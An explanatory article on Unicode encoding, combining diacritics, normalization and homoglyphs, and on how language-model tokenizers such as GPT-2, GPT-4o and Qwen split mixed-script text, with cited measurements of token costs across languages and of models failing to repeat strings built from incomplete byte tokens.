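# How language models handle mixed-script strings and stray combining diacritics

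## Letters, accents and look-alikes in Unicode

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. In some of that text, a word may mix letters from two alphabets, an accent may sit on a letter that never normally takes one, or a character may look exactly like another but have a different number inside the computer. How a model handles such text depends first on how computers store writing. Almost all of them now follow Unicode, a standard that the non-profit Unicode Consortium maintains.

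Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then converts each number into an embedding, a list of values learned during training that it uses as a starting point for interpreting the token in context. Two words that look the same but are encoded differently usually become different tokens with different embeddings. Nothing in the design links them, so the model has to learn any link from its training text.

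### Code points, bytes and visible characters

Unicode gives every character a number, called its code point, written in hexadecimal after "U+". The Latin small letter a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic small letter а is U+0430. Most of the 1,114,112 code points are still unassigned. Version 18.0 (September 2026) encodes 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's announcement.

Files and networks carry bytes, so each code point has to be encoded as bytes, usually with UTF-8. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a study of how unusual characters distort linguists' text collections, reports that 98.3% of websites use UTF-8. It uses one byte for each unaccented English letter, digit or common punctuation sign, two for accented Latin, Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters, three for Hindi, Thai and most Chinese characters, and four for everything above U+FFFF. The first byte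 of a character shows how many more follow, and its value never occurs in a later position. Software that starts reading in the middle of a text can therefore find the start of the current character by looking back a few bytes.

A single character, as a reader sees it, may be made up of several code points. This unit is called a grapheme cluster, and it consists of a base character and anything attached to it. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Characters and Combining Marks* gives the example of a string containing a Latin a, the Hindi syllable नि (ni), a Chinese character and a sign for a horse from the Bronze Age script Linear B. A reader sees four characters, but the string has five code points because the Hindi syllable combines a consonant and a vowel sign. The string takes up 14 bytes in UTF-8, and its length is six in Java and Windows, which count in 16-bit units.

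### Base characters and combining marks

Any letter, digit, punctuation mark, symbol or space can be a base character. A combining mark, such as the acute accent U+0301, attaches to the base before it, so the letter a followed by a combining diaeresis and then u spells äu, not aü.

Unicode does not restrict which combining marks can follow which base characters. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that sets out its principles, states that "all sequences of character codes are permitted". Its example is an Arabic annotation mark on a Chinese character, which is valid although few fonts would draw it well and it would hardly make sense. A stray mark, meaning an accent on a base that no writing system pairs it with, is therefore valid Unicode. This freedom lets a linguist who needs a Z with a stroke, a cedilla and a diaeresis write it with existing characters,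 without asking for a new letter to be encoded.

Many accented letters have their own code points because older standards had them and Unicode had to be able to convert text from those standards and back. The letter é can be written as the single code point U+00E9 or as e followed by U+0301. Unicode treats these two spellings as canonically equivalent, meaning they stand for the same character and should look and behave alike. A weaker relation, compatibility equivalence, connects characters that represent the same underlying character but may differ in appearance or use, such as an ordinary letter and its double-width form for East Asian typesetting.

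### The four normalization forms

The same text can be encoded in several equivalent ways, so a program that compares strings needs a way to convert them to one form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four such forms: NFD, NFC, NFKD and NFKC. For all four, the program splits each character into its parts until none can be split further, then sorts each run of combining marks into a fixed order. NFC and NFKC add a final step that joins each base and mark for which a suitable single code point exists. NFKD and NFKC, where the K stands for compatibility, also replace compatibility variants, which NFD and NFC leave unchanged, with the plain character.

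| Text | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin e + acute (U+0065 U+0301) | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| Cyrillic а + acute (U+0430 U+0301) | U+0430 U+0301 | U+0430 U+0301 | U+0430 U+0301 | U+0430 U+0301 |
| Fullwidth a (U+FF41) | U+FF41 | U+FF41 | U+0061 | U+0061 |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 |

The composed normalization forms, NFC and NFKC, merge Latin e and a combining acute accent into one code point. Cyrillic а and the same accent, which Russian dictionaries use to mark stress, remain two code points in all four normalization forms because no older standard supplied a single code point for the pair. This is a historical accident and has little to do with the script. Macedonian ќ, for example, is a Cyrillic letter with an acute accent and has its own code point.

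The Unicode Consortium permanently fixed the set of compositions at version 3.1 of the standard, because text normalized under one version must remain normalized under every later one. If it added a single code point for Q with a caron, or for Cyrillic а with an acute, NFC would still represent each as a letter followed by a combining mark.

The table's last two rows cover characters that a reader may take for a Latin a. NFKC converts the fullwidth letter to U+0061 because Unicode records it as a variant of the Latin a. It leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged because Unicode has no such record for it.

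The Unicode Consortium advises programs to treat canonically equivalent strings as equal, which they can easily do by normalizing text to NFC or NFD. It is much more cautious about NFKC and NFKD, which lose information. They turn superscripts into ordinary digits, so 2⁵ becomes 25, and they remove the styling that mathematicians use to distinguish letters standing for different quantities. The Consortium compares these forms to converting a text to capitals, which helps with some tasks but damages the text for others. Di Cristofaro still chose NFKC for linguistic data, and proposed keeping the original spelling in a separate annotation.

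The composed normalization forms leave certain letters split in a handful of scripts, so they don't always use fewer code points. For example, the Hindi letter क़ (qa) has its own code point, but NFC turns it into a consonant plus a dot. Joining two normalized strings can also produce a string that isn't normalized. If one string ends in a and the next begins with a combining circumflex, each can be in NFC by itself, but the joined text is not until a program merges the two characters into â.

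### Several marks, very many marks, and marks without a base

When a letter carries more than one combining mark, normalization may reorder the marks. A q with a dot above and a dot below looks the same whichever dot the writer typed first, because the dots occupy different positions. Unicode gives every mark a number, called its combining class, and normalization sorts neighbouring marks by that number. The dot below has class 220 and the dot above has class 230, so the dot below always comes first after normalization. A macron and a diaeresis both go above the letter and share a class. Normalization preserves their order because it determines which mark is nearer the letter.

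Unicode sets no limit on how many combining marks may follow one base character. Any limit would have to suit every writing system, including those that regularly stack several marks. The Unicode Consortium gives the extreme example of a digit 2 followed by 10,000 umlauts, one dot below and a digit 3. This text is valid, if meaningless, but the dot below has to move directly after the 2, so a program must read 10,003 characters before it can output anything. For systems that cannot handle this, the Consortium offers an optional format that allows at most 30 such marks in a row. It breaks up longer runs by inserting an invisible character, the combining grapheme joiner, and leaves ordinary text unchanged. Text broken up this way is no longer canonically equivalent to the original.

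A mark can also have no base, for example at the start of a text or after a tab. The Unicode Consortium calls this an isolated combining character and lets software display it as if it were a base. Whistler (2003), in *Re: Display of Isolated Nonspacing Marks*, a message to a Unicode mailing list, warned that anyone who leaves U+0301 alone is "at the mercy of" the display software, which might put the accent on a dotted circle or do something else. Writers who want to show an accent by itself should put it after a no-break space. An ordinary space also counts as a base, so a mark after one is not technically isolated, and an accent that a typist accidentally separates from its letter may well attach to the space between two words.

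### Look-alikes and the Script property

Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek ο look alike in most fonts, but Unicode encodes them separately because they belong to different scripts, which many older encodings also distinguished. Merging look-alikes would have made other operations, such as case conversion, harder. The Unicode Consortium points out that three different capital letters look like a D with a bar, and each has its own lower-case form. If all three shared a code point, a program could not determine which lower-case letter to produce.

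Such look-alikes are usually called homoglyphs, though authors define the term differently. Di Cristofaro includes styled letters such as the double-struck 𝔸 used in mathematics. Normalization can convert these to plain letters, but it cannot undo a change of alphabet. When Di Cristofaro normalized a list of 8,160 Latin and general-purpose characters with NFKC, 5,850 distinct ones remained. Di Cristofaro sets aside the pairs that normalization leaves unchanged, arguing that they mislead only the human eye. That is reasonable for the study's example, the digit 1 and the letter l, as long as writers use each correctly. But a Cyrillic а inside an English word also affects software, which processes the result as an unfamiliar word.

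A program can detect a mixed-script word by looking up each character's Script property, which assigns the character to a writing system such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari (the script of Hindi). Some characters belong to no single script. The pound sign and 𝔸 both have the value Common, so a Latin word containing a double-struck letter like 𝔸 does not count as mixed-script under this property.

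Many combining marks have the Script value Inherited, which means that they take on the script of the character they follow. Unicode uses this value because it encodes an accent once for all its uses. U+0301, for example, is used in Latin, Greek and Cyrillic, and marks stress in one language, tone in another and a separate letter of the alphabet in a third. If Unicode assigned it to Latin, every accented Greek word in decomposed form would appear to mix two scripts. Marks that only one script uses, such as the Hebrew vowel points, have that script as their value. The Script_Extensions property lists the scripts in which a shared character occurs.

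Combining accents inherit the script of their base letter, so the Script property cannot be used to detect stray ones. A Latin consonant still counts as wholly Latin even with twenty accents it never takes. The Unicode Consortium also classes Script as an informative property, so software may depart from the published values and still conform to the standard. Two programs can therefore disagree about whether the same string is mixed-script.

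### Ordinary text that looks unusual

Everything described so far also occurs in ordinary text. Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet and often puts two marks on one vowel, one for its quality and one for the tone. The letter ệ, for example, has a circumflex and a dot below. It is three code points in NFD but one in NFC, because Unicode has single code points for the Vietnamese combinations.

Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, puts a dot under certain vowels and marks tone above them. Tone distinguishes words: ọkọ is a husband, ọkọ̀ a vehicle and ọkọ́ a hoe. Unicode has a single code point for ọ but none for ọ with a tone mark, so the accented letter takes two even in NFC. The same is true of Navajo vowels with a hook and an acute accent. The Unicode Consortium answers requests for single Navajo code points by saying that combining marks are the way to write these letters and that new code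 points would only add more spellings. This is hard to dispute as a matter of encoding, but it means that however carefully the writer types, Yoruba ọ̀ takes two code points while French é can take one, although readers see each as a single letter.

Hebrew and Arabic mostly leave short vowels unwritten, but children's books, poetry and scripture show them as marks on the consonants. In some Hebrew text the order of two vowel points matters, and normalization would reverse it unless the writer puts a combining grapheme joiner between them. Hindi vowel signs are required, and removing them as if they were accents turns नि (ni) into न (na), a different syllable. The sign for i is drawn to the left of its consonant but stored after it.

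A phonetic transcription of the English word "thin" combines Latin letters with the Greek letter θ, so it is a mixed-script string. In phonetic notation, the small raised h in pʰ marks a puff of breath after the consonant. NFKC normalization replaces it with a plain h, so the transcription then describes a different pronunciation.

In a year of Instagram posts by 13 fashion brands, Di Cristofaro found words in styled letters, as well as Japanese and Chinese characters in mainly English material. Companies and private users choose styled letters for their looks, as they would choose a typeface, where the platform offers no choice of font.

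Persian spelling relies on an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C). Letters in the Arabic script join to their neighbours, and this character stops two letters from joining without putting a space between them. Standard Persian spelling uses it inside many common words, e.g. between the prefix mi- and the verb in می‌خواهم ("I want"), although many people omit it or type a space. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) signals that letters should connect, and it also combines simpler emoji into a single one. Deleting all invisible characters would therefore damage a lot of legitimate text. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, cite a web crawl of July 2026 in which Persian was the main language of 0.7% of pages, slightly more than Arabic.

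## How a tokenizer cuts up unusual text

Some tokenizers first normalize text by converting it to one of the four Unicode normalization forms. Most tokenizers then use a pattern to cut the text into pieces, usually single words with the space before them, in a step called pre-tokenization. Within each piece, the tokenizer joins bytes or characters into larger units, called tokens, using rules it learned from sample text. If a character has no token, the tokenizer writes it as bytes or replaces it with an "unknown" symbol.

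Stray combining marks disrupt tokenization mainly during pre-tokenization, where many patterns split a word at every mark. A homoglyph usually passes through normalization and pre-tokenization unchanged. It makes a difference only when the tokenizer matches the text to tokens, because its bytes differ from those of the letter it resembles.

### Normalization

Many tokenizers skip normalization. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. The last column of the paper's table of tokenizer settings covers invisible characters such as the Persian non-joiner.

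| Tokenizer | Normalization | Zero-width characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2, Tekken, BLOOM, Gemma-2, Phi-3, Comma | none | kept, as tokens |
| Qwen-3, Aya | NFC | kept, as tokens |
| TokenMonster | NFD | kept, as tokens |
| XGLM | NFKC | replaced or removed |
| mBERT | none | replaced or removed |
| ByT5 | none | kept, as three bytes each |

Without normalization, a vocabulary can contain two different tokens that both look like é, one for the single code point and one for the letter plus accent. NFC normalization prevents this by first merging the letter and accent into the single code point. It leaves unchanged a q with an acute accent or a Cyrillic а in a Latin word.

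NFC therefore protects accented Vietnamese letters better than Yoruba ones. *Yorùbá in Unicode* (2026) attributes this to Unicode freezing its list of compositions when the list covered the Vietnamese letters but not the equivalent Yoruba ones. When Qwen-3 normalizes Yoruba ọkọ̀ ("vehicle"), the last accent remains a separate code point, and its splitting pattern then cuts the accent off.

XGLM's tokenizer handles styled letters far better than most because NFKC normalization first converts them to plain letters. For the same reason, the model cannot output styled letters.

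Measured gains from normalization are small. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) reports an experiment with a Hindi parser, a program that works out which word in a sentence depends on which. Normalizing inconsistently encoded training and test data raised the parser's score from 87.09 to 87.38. In *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025), Brahma, Karthika and colleagues trained tokenizers for 17 languages with and without a script-specific clean-up. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, the clean-up lowered the average number of tokens per word by about 3%, from 1.717 to 1.664. It also went beyond Unicode equivalence by changing some spellings, replacing a dot that marks a nasal sound with the matching nasal consonant.

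### The splitting patterns of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI publishes its splitting patterns in the source code of tiktoken, its tokenizer library. They are regular expressions, formulas that define which runs of characters belong together. In this notation `\p{L}` stands for any letter, `\p{M}` for any combining mark and `\p{N}` for any digit or other number. The main rule for words has changed twice:

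| Model | Rule for a word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ` ?\p{L}+` | an optional space, then letters |
| GPT-4 | `[^\r\n\p{L}\p{N}]?\p{L}+` | at most one character that is not a letter, number or line break, then letters |
| GPT-4o | `[^\r\n\p{L}\p{N}]?[A\p{M}]*[a\p{M}]+`, with A short for capital and caseless letters, and a for small and caseless ones | the same optional character, then any capitals, then small letters, with caseless letters and marks allowed throughout |

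GPT-4o has a second rule for words in capitals, which also allows marks. According to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken*, GPT-3.5 shares GPT-4's encoding. Other companies copied the patterns. *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an independent Rust version of the library, lists the same pattern for Llama 3 as for GPT-4, and one for Qwen that differs only in how it splits numbers.

GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o split the word naïve differently when its diaeresis is a separate code point, so that the text consists of n, a, i, U+0308, v and e. GPT-2's rule for letters matches only "nai", because Unicode does not class the diaeresis as a letter. A later rule, meant for punctuation, matches the diaeresis alone, and "ve" becomes a third piece. GPT-4's rule also stops after "nai", but it allows one optional character before a run of letters, so the next piece is the diaeresis followed by "ve". This separates the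 diaeresis from the i it belongs to and groups it with the v. GPT-4o's rule keeps the whole word in one piece. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) confirms this behavior with the example of "café".

In Hindi and Nepali, the same rules split ordinary words, because most vowels are combining marks. The word नेपाली (nepālī, "Nepali") consists of three consonants, each with a vowel sign. GPT-2's pattern splits it into six single-character pieces. GPT-4's pattern splits it into four pieces, three of which begin with a vowel sign that belongs to the consonant before it. GPT-4o's pattern leaves the word whole.

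GPT-4's rule allows only one leading character before letters, so a run of two or more marks between letters becomes its own piece. GPT-4o's pattern would keep even twenty accents with their letter, but it allows marks only in words, so it separates an accent from a digit. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) proposes patterns that keep a mark with any kind of base character.

GPT-4o's change also did not affect the Persian non-joiner, which Unicode classes as a formatting character rather than a mark. GPT-2's pattern splits می‌خواهم ("I want") into three pieces, the prefix, the non-joiner and the verb. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o patterns both split it into two, with the non-joiner at the start of the verb.

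None of the three patterns splits a word at a homoglyph just because it comes from another script, since Latin and Cyrillic letters both match `\p{L}` and none of the patterns refers to a script. GPT-4o's pattern distinguishes capitals from lower-case letters but not one alphabet from another, although a comment in *tiktoken 3.5.1* credits it with better splitting of mixed scripts. The pattern would cut before a Cyrillic capital in the middle of a lower-case Latin word, just as it would before a Latin capital.

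### From pieces to tokens

Most current models use byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE). The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes. A program then finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges it into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into pieces, turns each piece into bytes, and applies the merges in the order they were learned, never across pieces.

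Each piece therefore yields at least one token and at most one token per byte, which limits a word's token count whatever the vocabulary. The table gives these limits for four spellings of "naive"; the minimum is the number of pieces. Qwen-3 applies NFC first, which combines a separate diaeresis with its letter, so that spelling produces the same tokens as the one with a single "ï" character.

| Spelling | Bytes | Pieces, GPT-2 | Pieces, GPT-4 | Pieces, GPT-4o | Pieces, Qwen-3 |
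|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| naïve, with ï as one code point | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| naïve, with i and U+0308 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| nаive, with a Cyrillic а | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row spells "naive" with a Cyrillic а, which takes two bytes where the Latin letter takes one. A token for "naive" consists of five particular bytes, so no sequence of merges can turn these six bytes into that token. If the vocabulary has no token that mixes the two alphabets, the word needs at least three tokens: "n", "а" and "ive".

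Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish word ineğin ("of the cow"), in which ğ is a single code point. GPT-2 and GPT-4o both split it into three tokens, "ine", "ğ" and "in". XGLM produces four because it also splits "ine". GPT-4o splits the misspelling "inekin", which has no accented letter, into only two tokens, "ine" and "kin", so a correctly accented word can take more tokens than a misspelled one.

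### The floor that more data cannot lower

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026, *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*) discovered the effect of the splitting pattern while building a tokenizer for English and Nepali. It used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed that it had been trained on too little Nepali, so they added more and retrained it, but the figure did not change.

A text can never have fewer tokens than the pieces it is first split into. In the test text used by Regmi and colleagues, Nepali needs at least 4.67 tokens per word under GPT-2's letters-only rule, and at least 1.14 when marks are added to the letter class. They then trained two tokenizers that differed only in this character class. The letters-only tokenizer needed 4.78 tokens per word, just above its minimum, and the other needed 1.58. When they raised the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95%, the letters-only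 result changed by 1.7% and the other by 33.9%.

English text needed 2.1% more tokens with the better pattern. The pattern splits English exactly as before, but it also allows whole Nepali words to become tokens, and these take up vocabulary entries that would otherwise have gone to English words.

A tokenizer that keeps marks with letters can still split words into many tokens. DeepSeek-V3's pattern keeps them together, but its tokenizer uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to the small amount of Devanagari in its training data. Llama-3, with GPT-4's pattern, uses fewer, at 3.76. GPT-4o uses 2.32, GPT-4 6.98 and GPT-2 10.97, while all five use between 1.2 and 1.3 tokens per English word.

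The letters-only rule is still common, though less so in newer models. Regmi and colleagues found it in 63.3% of the 1,345 popular text-generation models they could classify on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Many of these are adaptations of the same few originals, but the share is still 52.9% if each tokenizer counts once. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (Chaudhary, 2026) compares token counts for the same sentences in Nepali and English. Qwen3 needed 4.42 times as many tokens for Nepali as for English. Qwen3.5, whose pattern keeps marks with letters, needed 2.20 times as many, though its larger vocabulary may explain part of the improvement.

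Developers who want to adapt an existing model to a new language usually add tokens and train it further. Chaudhary shows that the same lower limit still applies. However many merges they add to Llama-3, Nepali will need at least 2.19 times as many tokens as English. Ten published extensions of Llama and Qwen models, for six scripts, were already within 4% of their limits. When Chaudhary also changed the splitting pattern and added 32,000 merges, Nepali needed only 1.01 times as many tokens as English, and the tokens for English text did not change.

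Using fewer tokens did not improve these models, at least not with little training. Chaudhary trained small Llama and Qwen models further on Nepali and English, and those with their original tokenizers predicted unseen Nepali text best. Regmi and colleagues had found the opposite for models trained from scratch: the better pattern lowered the prediction error on Nepali by 4.4% for the same amount of computing. The results are compatible because a model trained from scratch learns its tokens along with everything else, while an existing model has to learn thousands of new tokens and can reuse little of what it learned about the old ones.

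### Characters without a token

Byte-level tokenizers can represent any text because their vocabulary includes every possible byte. A character too rare to have its own token is split into two, three or four tokens, each holding part of it. This also happens to combining marks. Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Diacritics Matter?* that Jais, a family of Arabic-focused models, splits single Arabic vowel marks into several byte tokens because its vocabulary lacks them. In fully marked text, Jais averages 0.9 characters per token.

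Other tokenizers lose the text. mBERT replaces the whole word ineğin with its unknown symbol, so the model receives none of the word. Altıntaş and colleagues report that XGLM and mBERT both do the same to the Japanese flag emoji, although their overview lists XGLM among the tokenizers that fall back on bytes.

Some tokenizers delete characters without replacing them. Regmi and colleagues tokenized text, converted the tokens back to text, and compared the result with the original. The tokenizer of the translation model NLLB-200 had dropped curly quotation marks, some dashes, and the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, which made up 0.2% of the characters in the Nepali text. Dropping characters makes a tokenizer look more efficient than it is, so they did not compare its token counts with those of the other tokenizers.

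### Whether programs follow the tokenizer's settings

A model usually comes with a file that specifies its normalization, splitting pattern and merges, but the program that runs the model does not always follow it. In version 5 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the class for Qwen tokenizers ignores the pattern in the file and builds its own from a fixed formula. Chaudhary noticed this because the replacement pattern silently undid the repair for Nepali, and got around it by loading the file with a generic class.

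Hugging Face's byte-level pre-tokenizer applies GPT-2's pattern unless the file explicitly turns it off. Regmi and colleagues point out that GPT-2's own file omits the setting, so anyone who took its absence to mean "off" would wrongly conclude that GPT-2 doesn't use the pattern.

A tokenizer can also lose its normalization when someone rewrites it for another program. *tiktoken 3.5.1* defines each tokenizer by its merges, pattern and special tokens, and has no place for normalization. Its version of Qwen's tokenizer will therefore cut a decomposed "naïve" in two unless the user converts the text to NFC first. Qwen's own settings prevent this split. *tiktoken 3.5.1* also gives Mistral's Tekken tokenizer the GPT-4 pattern, while Altıntaş and colleagues list Tekken with the GPT-4o pattern. Measurements by Regmi and colleagues support the GPT-4o pattern, since Tekken needs fewer tokens for Nepali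 than any letters-only tokenizer they tested.

OpenVINO, a toolkit for running models, includes Unicode normalization tables in its tokenizer converter. The developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, translate splitting patterns by hand because C++'s standard regular expression library does not support classes such as `\p{L}`. Because many programs implement tokenizers separately, the same model can receive different tokens for the same accented word, depending on the program.

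### What unusual text costs in tokens

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Text that breaks into more tokens therefore costs more and takes longer to process, and less of it fits within the limit.

Arabic makes a good test because the same text is correct with or without its vowel marks. Inoue and colleagues counted the tokens per word with all marks removed, with the marks that the writers had used, and with every possible mark:

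| Tokenizer | No marks | Marks as written | All marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| ALLaM (Arabic-focused) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Jais 2 (Arabic-focused) | 1.9 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

The middle column comes from a collection in which most words carry marks. Everyday Arabic is much closer to the first column, because only 1.3% of words in news have any marks.

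GPT-4o needs more tokens than Llama for fully marked Arabic text, even though its pattern keeps marks inside words and Llama's does not. The pattern therefore can't be the main cause, and the vocabulary is a more likely one. GPT-4o's vocabulary has roughly 2,100 purely Arabic tokens, but few can help with marked words because only 92 tokens contain a mark. When a mark stands between the letters of a common word, the merges that would build that word no longer apply.

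Inoue and colleagues also gave nine models three Arabic tests, on school subjects, culture and trustworthiness, at each of the three levels of marking. The models handled the marks already in the questions well, and often did better with them than without. Their results fell significantly when every word was fully marked. However, fewer than 2% of the words in the culture and trustworthiness tests had marks to begin with, so those tests provide little evidence of how models handle ordinary marking. A program added the full marks and got about one word in nine wrong, so these errors, as well as the extra tokens, may have lowered the results.

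African languages need extra tokens mostly because of the tokenizer's vocabulary. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran eleven tokenizers on the same sentences in English and 20 African languages. With the tokenizer that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, the median African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Amharic needed 7.4 times as many, and Bambara in the West African N'Ko script needed 8.92 times as many. Cuts at vowel marks don't explain the Amharic figure, because Amharic script has no such marks and this tokenizer's pattern wouldn't cut at them anyway. Even with the best tokenizer in the study, Gemma 4's, the African languages needed an average of 2.38 times as many tokens per word as English.

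Somide treats these ratios as a measure of how many more tokens a language needs to say the same thing, which is only roughly right. Languages such as Zulu put into one long word what English says in several, so a Zulu sentence has fewer words, and comparing tokens per word overstates the difference. Somide also converted all text to NFC before counting, so the figures leave out any extra tokens from accents that people type as separate code points. This omission matters most for languages with tone marks, such as Yoruba.

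For the languages of India, the splitting pattern makes a large difference. *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) compares a tokenizer trained with GPT-2's pattern to one trained with Llama 4's, which keeps marks with letters as GPT-4o's does. The paper reports an improvement of 38–40%, but its table shows a larger one. Llama 4's pattern cut Hindi from 3.47 to 1.36 tokens per word (61%) and Tamil from 6.53 to 2.07 (68%). Averaged over all 22 Indian languages in the table, the drop is 54%. The lower figure may come from another comparison in the paper, in which the finished MUTANT tokenizer beat Llama 4's by 39.5%.

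Tokenization got worse for three of the 22 languages. Urdu rose from 1.29 to 1.47 tokens per word, Sindhi from 1.30 to 1.45 and Santali from 2.71 to 3.60. Urdu usually leaves its short vowels unwritten, so GPT-2's pattern had few marks to cut at, and there was little for the new pattern to fix. But whole words from the other languages could now become tokens and compete with Urdu words for the same vocabulary, as Nepali words had with English ones.

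## Tokens that hold only part of a character

Byte-level BPE merges the neighbouring bytes that occur together most often, regardless of character boundaries, so it can create tokens that start or stop in the middle of a character. Such a token is not readable by itself, because its leftover bytes form a character only when combined with the bytes of a neighbouring token.

### How merges cut through characters

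Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, give the example of the string サーミ能. It has four characters of three bytes each:

| Character | サ | ー | ミ | 能 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | E3 82 B5 | E3 83 BC | E3 83 9F | E8 83 BD |

The tokenizer splits these twelve bytes into two tokens. The first consists of サー and the first two bytes of ミ (E3 83), and the second consists of the last byte of ミ (9F) and 能.

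Both tokens probably come from common words. In サービス ("service") and サーバー ("server"), サー is followed by E3 83, the first two bytes of most katakana, the Japanese letters in this string. The byte 9F comes directly before 能 in 機能 and 功能, the Japanese and Chinese words for "function", because it is the last byte of both 機 and 功. サーミ is the Japanese name of the Sámi people of northern Europe, and few texts would put 能 ("ability") directly after it. When one does, the tokenizer splits ミ across two tokens that have hardly ever appeared next to each other.

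In some scripts, text is normally represented with incomplete tokens. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare et al., 2025) shows how GPT-4's tokenizer splits अग्निमीळे, a Sanskrit phrase meaning "I praise Agni", into twelve tokens for nine code points. The first letter, अ, takes two tokens, one for the bytes E0 A4, which many Devanagari letters share, and one for the byte 85. A later token contains a whole combining sign and the first two bytes of the next consonant. GPT-4's splitting pattern allows this because it puts a combining mark in the same piece as the letter after it.

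Incomplete tokens are also one reason vocabulary files look garbled. These files normally contain UTF-8 text, which cannot represent part of a character. GPT-2's developers therefore assigned a printable character to each of the 256 bytes, and other models' vocabulary files use the same system. In such a file, Cyrillic а appears as Ð° and the bytes E3 83 appear as ãĥ.

Jang and colleagues counted the incomplete tokens in five vocabularies. These tokens made up about 1% of each vocabulary, ranging from 1,222 in the Korean model Exaone 3.0 to 2,956 in Cohere's Command-R.

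Another kind of tokenizer, called byte-fallback, avoids most of them. Every token it learns by merging must consist of whole characters, so it has no token like the one that joins 9F to 能. It also has a token for each single byte, which it uses to spell out anything else. Gemma 3 uses three of these single-byte tokens for ꙮ, a letter that occurs in one 15th-century manuscript. Firestone and colleagues list Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3 and Phi-3 as byte-fallback models, and Llama 3, Qwen, OLMo and all OpenAI models since GPT-2 as byte-level ones.

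### Unfamiliar pairs of incomplete tokens

Jang and colleagues were the first to test systematically how models handle incomplete tokens in unfamiliar combinations. They expected failures partly because an incomplete token can only appear next to tokens that supply its missing bytes, so it appears in few contexts. Its own bytes also narrow down the character very little. The bytes E3 83 can begin any of 64 characters, and 9F can end characters in many scripts, so the model depends heavily on the neighbouring token to identify the character.

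To build their test strings, Jang and colleagues sorted the incomplete tokens into those that end with part of a character and those that begin with part of one. They then paired tokens whose bytes complete each other. Some pairs can never occur in practice because the tokenizer would divide the resulting text differently, so they converted each pair to text, tokenized it again, and kept the pair only if the same two tokens came back. This left about 36,000 pairs for Exaone and almost 1.5 million for Command-R. From these they chose pairs that combine scripts from different languages, which are very unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data, and called them improbable bigrams.

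Models often fail on tokens that they rarely saw in training, whether or not those tokens are complete. To rule this out as the cause, Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary by an estimate of how well trained its tokens were, and used only incomplete tokens from the better-trained half. For comparison, they replaced both tokens in each pair with complete tokens that ranked just below them, so the comparison pairs were, if anything, slightly less well trained.

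Three prompts were meant to make the model repeat the string. In one, the user asked what the string meant. In another, the user said they had heard it that day and asked if the model knew it. The third involved usernames. A string counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong all three times. The last column of the table shows the results of a second test with the same strings, in which no token held part of a character.

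| Model | Improbable bigrams | Pairs of complete tokens | Same strings as the first column, without incomplete tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 0% | 3% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 79% | 26% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38% | 2% | 14% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| Command-R | 56% | 9% | 57% |

Each figure is based on 100 strings, except for Mistral-Nemo's, which is based on 71. All five models failed far more often on the improbable bigrams than on the pairs of complete tokens, but this comparison doesn't show why. Although the tokens were matched by training, the complete pairs did not have to mix scripts, so those strings may have been easier in themselves.

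The second test removes this difference by using the same text. Jang and colleagues cut each string on both sides of the divided character and tokenized the parts separately, so that サーミ能 became サー, ミ and 能. For Llama 3.1, the failure rate fell from 43% to 3%.

For Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, this rules out the strange text as the main cause and makes a general difficulty with unfamiliar input unlikely. The new token sequences were longer, and the tokenizer would never produce them, yet both models were much better at repeating them. This fits other evidence that models handle unusual tokenizations fairly well.

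The result is weaker for Exaone, where about two thirds of the failures remained. Command-R did not improve at all, so something other than incomplete tokens evidently makes these strings hard for it. Jang and colleagues suggest that Command-R's tokens may have been trained differently because its vocabulary is about twice as large as the other models', but they did not test this.

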